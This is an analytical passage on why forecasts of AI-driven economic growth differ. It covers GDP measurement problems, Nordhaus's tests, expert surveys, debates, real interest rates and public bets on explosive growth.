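If AI makes a service extremely cheap, GDP may record very little of the benefit. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantities of goods and services, weighted by each one's share of spending. When the price of a service collapses, people usually spend less on it in total, so its weight shrinks just as its quantity is rising fastest.

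A hypothetical economy spends $5 of every $100 on legal and accounting advice. AI cuts the price of advice by 90%, people use twice as much of it, and nothing else changes. Spending on advice falls from $5 to $1. Total output grows by 5% at the old prices, from $100 to $105, but by only 0.5% at the new prices, from $95.50 to $96. The official US method takes the geometric average of the two growth factors, 1.05 and 1.005, which gives growth of 2.7%.

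This assumes that statisticians notice the fall in price. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If they treated the cheap AI advice as a different product and left their price index for advice unchanged, they would record a 4% fall in GDP, because revenue fell by $4. The same improvement could therefore appear as fast growth or as a recession, at least until the lawyers and accountants found other work.

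New products cause a related problem. GDP counts a drug that cures a fatal disease at the price patients pay, not at what their lives are worth to them. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* suggests that better health might matter more for human well-being than any boost AI gives to economic growth. Trammell goes further and argues that once robots can build more robots, either GDP or prosperity could explode without the other. For instance, GDP could explode with little gain in well-being if people kept moving their spending to whichever new product's output was growing fastest, however little they valued the extra units.

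The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge capital outlays, and understate AI's wider effects on productivity. Many companies treat the cost of training a model as a running expense, like rent, although the trained model is an asset they will use for some time.

Mismeasurement can't account for the whole gap between the forecasts. If the economy grew 30% a year while official statistics reported 2%, the statistics would be missing more than nine-tenths of the growth, and people would notice that they were becoming ten times as rich every nine years. Mismeasurement could easily hide one or two percentage points of annual growth, which is as much as AI adds in most of the economists' forecasts.

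### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic data should look like in the years before growth explodes. In his model, an explosion requires information and computers to be good substitutes for everything else, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. Their share of the economy would then grow as they got cheaper. Nordhaus derived several signs of an approaching explosion, found that most were missing, and concluded that the singularity was not near. Data since then have changed this assessment only slightly.

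| Sign that growth is about to explode | Recent US data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Output per hour up 2.7% in 2025, but adjusted TFP almost flat in the year to early 2026 | Unclear |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | About 35% on average since 1950, 42% in 2023 | Slowly, and since before generative AI |
| Capital grows faster than output | Investment in AI is booming, while most other investment is shrinking relative to GDP | Unclear |
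| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Data centres and their equipment now take 2.5% of GDP a year | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | AI computing is cheaper, memory chips dearer | Mixed |
| Wages rise ever faster | GDP grew at only 1.75% a year in early 2026 | No sign |
| People spend more of their income on information goods | Computers' share of business income had fallen to 3.0% before the AI boom; sales of AI are growing from a small base | Not yet |

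The clearest change is in what firms invest in. Furman calculates that business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Investment would shift this way in any technology boom, including one that ended badly, so the shift shows what investors expect from AI rather than what it has achieved.

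Prices are harder to interpret. Soto and colleagues report that the cost of a given amount of AI computing has dropped steeply in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other inputs to data centres have risen in price enough to raise overall inflation. These increases are an example of a weak link, where demand for one component exceeds what factories can make. New factories could remove the shortage in a few years.

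The wage test works only for some kinds of growth explosion. In Nordhaus's model, wages rise because each worker has more and more machines to work with. But if machines could do every job, output could explode while wages stayed flat or fell. Capital's share of income would then be a better guide, because it would rise quickly as machines replaced people.

All these tests also respond slowly. Capital's share has taken decades to rise by a few percentage points, and statisticians publish productivity figures months late and then revise them. The tests could give years of warning if AI spread gradually through the economy, as computers did, but very little if the acceleration happened inside AI companies first, because most of those companies' work on improving their own models never appears in the national accounts as output.

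## Surveys, structured debates, market prices and bets

Surveys, debates, markets and bets can show what people expect now and where their reasoning diverges, but economic data cannot yet settle which camp's forecast is right.

### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The resulting paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each level and forecast economic growth if AI reached it.

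In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

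| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Same, if rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | Same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are median forecasts of average annual growth over five years. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with an 80% range of 1 to 7%. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than 3.5% a year was 1992–2001.

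This is hard to reconcile with the growth models, even the cautious ones. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, growth approaches 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, and the rapid scenario is more extreme. The economists mainly cite slow adoption. If progress is rapid, they expect people to use generative AI in 24% of their working hours in 2030, which could explain a modest effect by then. But they expect 62% by 2050, which makes slow adoption a much weaker explanation for the later growth forecast. They also cite an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

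The survey's web page showed past growth prominently, which may also have influenced the answers. According to the study's discussion, participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates. Five-year averages also hide a late acceleration. For example, growth of 2% for four years and 15% in the fifth averages only 4.5%.

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives GDP levels for the Anthropic scenarios, which allow a fairer comparison. Between January 2026 and January 2030, GDP grows by an average of 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 4.1% in the substantial one and 9.4% in the extreme one. The economists' 3.3% for a world of superhuman AI is therefore lower than the growth rate in Anthropic's substantial scenario, in which AI does only 12% of tasks.

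The wording of a question also affects the answer. Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults about what they expected of AI, then used their model to work out what the answers implied for the economy. The median respondent's answers matched the substantial scenario. When members of the public forecast growth directly, their median was 2.4%, so people's beliefs about AI may imply faster growth than people predict when asked for a number.

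In a newer Forecasting Research Institute survey, about 80% of each group expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (October 2026). The question was not about GDP. Four years of 5% growth would make the economy 22% larger, and many people might still describe that world as much like today's. The headline's $44 trillion matches GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario and comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called the prospect outlandish.

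Economists who forecast the next few years worry more about the AI investment boom ending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists in a survey dated 30 November expected continued growth. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause.

### Disagreement about AI's effects

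Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about economics. The institute's survey suggests the opposite. It splits the total spread in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
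| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts. The rest is disagreement between them, nearly all of it about how AI of a given capability would affect growth. The same holds for their forecasts for the late 2040s. They disagree even more about jobs, where disagreement about the same scenario accounts for 40% of the spread in forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force in 2050.

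The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario vary far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

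If they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same 13-point difference would change expected growth by nearly 4 points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter a lot. So the result applies to people who already think AI's economic effects are limited. It explains why economists disagree with one another but not why Aschenbrenner disagrees with Acemoglu, which is closer to what Cunningham was asking.

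Vague scenarios could also exaggerate disagreement about economics. One economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid while another imagines AI far beyond that, and the calculation would attribute the difference in their growth forecasts to economics. The written answers suggest this was a minor problem, since participants who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

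A separate panel gives some support to the survey's conclusion. In February 2026, its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. People can apparently become more optimistic about AI without changing their growth forecasts.

None of this shows what alignment researchers expect, because the institute did not recruit them as a group. Of the 52 AI experts, 27 were research and engineering staff chosen at random from AI companies, and 25 worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. The institute invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. It paid $100 an hour, which might well have been too little to attract AI researchers who expect machines to take over the field within two years.

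### Debates that changed few minds

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the institute's earlier attempt to get the two sides to agree, a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Participants read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing view.

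| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 5% | 2.5% |
| Median AI expert | 25% | 25% |

The experts' figure went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. In percentage points, the gap hardly changed, from 20 to 22.5.

The tournament had covered dozens of topics, so the institute next asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to focus on that topic alone. They spent 20 to 80 hours each over two months, and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. This project focused more on the danger from AI than on growth, so it is only indirect evidence about takeoff speed.

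The Asterisk essay, by one of the sceptics, attributes these failures to weak arguments on both sides. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on the assumptions, so it gives nobody a strong reason to change their mind. People therefore keep their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

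Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence.

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The table shows how evidence of different strengths would change the tournament's two starting beliefs.

| Strength of the evidence | Someone who starts at 5% | Someone who starts at 25% |
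|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |

Two reasonable people who start with very different views will still disagree widely unless the evidence is very strong, even if they agree on exactly how strong it is.

The tournament results fit this explanation only partly. If the two groups had agreed on how strong the arguments were, their odds should have changed by the same factor. The superforecasters' odds roughly halved. The same change would have taken the AI experts from 25% to about 14%, but they stayed at 25%. So the groups probably also disagreed about the strength of the arguments, unless the superforecasters were just moving closer to one another.

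Measurements have changed people's minds more than debates have. Imas became more confident that AI was raising productivity after a revision to official figures, and METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

### Where starting beliefs come from

Coey attributes the gap largely to economists taking weak links seriously, which would mean that their training explains it. But superforecasters and members of the public gave almost the same growth forecasts as the economists, and probably few of them have studied elasticities of substitution. Economists also disagree among themselves. Korinek and Acemoglu both use standard economic models but publish very different numbers. Training seems to affect people's forecasts less than it affects how they defend them.

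The choice of historical comparison looks more important. Tamay Besiroglu argued in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 Asterisk debate with the economist Matt Clancy, that accelerating growth is something of a historical norm, because growth sped up after both the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. He added that several East Asian economies had already grown at double-digit rates. But they did so largely by adopting technology that existed elsewhere, which the leading economies can't do.

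People who agree on the history can still draw very different conclusions from it. By Davidson's figures, world growth rose tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1400, and tenfold again by shortly after 1900. Someone who treats these as two random events in about 6,900 years would put the chance of another between 2022 and 2100 at about 2%, close to the superforecasters' final answer. Someone else might notice that the first increase took 6,400 years and the second only 500, and conclude that a third should take about 40. That increase should have come in the 1940s but didn't, so there is good reason not to extrapolate the pattern mechanically. But the first method leaves out the reason AI might be different, which is that it could restore the old feedback between output and the number of workers.

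Self-selection may affect who publishes forecasts more than who joins AI companies. People who expect explosive growth may be more likely to publish a forecast, since someone who expects 2.5% growth has little reason to write about it. This fits the evidence better, as published forecasts range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth, whereas the survey groups' medians for 2030 differ by only 0.1 points. People who expect AI to transform the world may also be more likely to join AI companies, but the survey gives this little support. Randomly chosen staff of AI companies, grouped with policy experts, had the same median forecast for 2030 as economists.

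The two camps also rarely meet. According to the blog Future Economist, hardly any PhD economists attended when Charles Jones lectured in Berkeley as part of a series on AI risk. Separate audiences would help different starting beliefs persist, although, judging by the tournament, bringing people together does little to change them.

The last explanation is that people's forecasts suit their employers. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, describes Korinek and Jones as part of Anthropic's economics team, and an AI company benefits if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Yet their paper for Anthropic is about as cautious about the returns to research as Jones's academic work with Tonetti, and Korinek had published the 18% scenario by 2024. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a 2025 Stanford seminar where Besiroglu spoke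 as head of the company Mechanize, but he had already written about explosive growth in 2023. In these cases, people seem to have held their views before they took their jobs.

An employer can still influence which results get attention. The Anthropic paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers can't tell what Korinek and Jones believe, and Clark and the press could pick out the $44 trillion figure from the most extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues did get comments from economists who expect much less from AI, including Acemoglu and Moll.

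The best explanation for why debate achieves so little seems to be that the two camps start with different beliefs, shaped by different readings of history. The gap looks wider than it is among experts in general because the people who publish forecasts are self-selected. AI Frontiers is right that the camps also disagree about assumptions that anyone can test, but a test will change minds only if its result is clear.

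### Real interest rates

The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked its panel whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over ten years. Pete Klenow of Stanford commented, "The stock market seems to think so." Market prices have an advantage over surveys because investors who are wrong lose money.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates are a better guide than share prices. Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In standard economic theory,

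real interest rate = ρ + θg,

where g is the expected growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, including because they might die first. The term θ, which Chow and colleagues write as σ, measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Expecting human extinction has a similar effect, because saving is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money. Real rates would therefore be high if investors took seriously the possibility that AI will cause either explosive growth or extinction.

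At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, real interest rates were low, at 1.6% on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or investors are badly wrong. If investors are wrong, anyone who knows better could make money by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimate the possible profit in the US government bond market alone at $1 trillion.

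The argument is strong against near-certainty but much weaker against moderate probabilities, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a bond matures in T years, and there is a chance p that before then people either all die or become so rich that an extra dollar means almost nothing to them. The bond is then worth buying only for the cases where neither happens, so buyers want an extra return of −ln(1−p)/T a year.

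| Chance of explosion or extinction before the bond matures | Extra return, 10-year bond | Extra return, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 90% chance of explosion or extinction within ten years would raise rates too much to miss. A 20% chance within thirty years would add only 0.7 points, and many other factors move rates by that much. With ordinary growth of 2%, the formula above gives a rate of 3% before considering AI, which is 1.4 points above the actual rate of 1.6%. Economists usually attribute this gap to ageing populations and the demand for safe investments. An error of that size could hide a 13% chance of explosion or extinction within ten years, or a 34% chance within thirty.

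Long-term rates have since risen, and the US 30-year real rate was around 2.5% for much of 2025. If AI explained the whole 0.9-point increase, it would correspond to a chance of about 24% over thirty years. But government borrowing also pushes rates up, and so does borrowing to build data centres, which companies might do even if they expected only moderate growth.

Another objection is that if AI enriches only a few people, everyone else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have more influence on market rates, and their wish to spend sooner would raise rates anyway. They add that 30% growth could not leave most of the economy untouched. These replies do not fully address wages. In some of the growth models, output grows explosively while pay stays flat or falls, and workers who expect to lose their jobs to machines should save more now, which would lower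 rates.

The historical evidence is also thin. Higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, but the data on inflation-linked bonds cover only 20 to 40 years, and the ten-year periods studied overlap. Chow and colleagues acknowledged these limits and ran no formal statistical tests. They found almost no research on how markets price the risk of extinction.

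They don't think share prices solve the problem. High share prices for chipmakers could reflect hopes that AI will go well, but not fears of extinction. Even good news about AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

### Bets on growth

Bettors can specify the exact outcome in dispute. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would soon make the US economy grow explosively. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the stakes.

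| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for a later official estimate. That clause could apply in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where 15.4% growth would be about 14.8% per person if the population grew by 0.5%.

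At these odds, MacAskill loses $10,000 or gains $40,000 for charity. The bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is

10,000 / (10,000 + 40,000) = 20%.

Someone who cared only about the money would take MacAskill's side if they thought the chance was above 20%, and Moll's if they thought it was below. The bet therefore doesn't show how far apart the two are, since people who believed 19% and 21% could take opposite sides. Moll and Imas's essay suggests that Moll puts the chance far below 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll.

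Money may also be worth less to the winner if growth explodes. If a dollar in that world is worth v times as much as in an ordinary one, the break-even chance becomes 1/(1 + 4v), which is 33% if a dollar is worth half as much and 71% if it is worth a tenth as much. Someone on MacAskill's side might therefore need to put the chance well above 20% before taking the bet. Someone on Moll's side could also accept it while thinking the chance was above 20%, because they would pay only in a world where everyone was richer.

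MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival, which makes v even harder to judge. Such a charity might badly need money during an explosion, or the money might come too late to help. Reputation also complicates the bet, because the bettors agreed to it in public and a well-known researcher may care more about being right than about $10,000 or $40,000. They put no money aside, so payment depends on honour, but the sums are adjusted for inflation.

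An earlier bet covers disaster as well as growth. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Both sides break even on average if the combined chance of the two outcomes is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Quadrupling output in twenty years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

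Caplan, an economist who expects AI to spread slowly like electricity, will judge the bet himself. He has agreed to count production that official statistics miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. The terms cover a catastrophe that halves output but cannot cover one that leaves nobody to pay or collect. They also cancel the payment if either bettor dies before the bet is settled.

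Alignment researchers who fear a disaster with no economic boom before it have no good way to bet on it. Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until a sudden end fits Moll's side of the August bet better than MacAskill's. But the winnings would be due in early 2034, and nobody could pay them if the disaster had already killed everyone.
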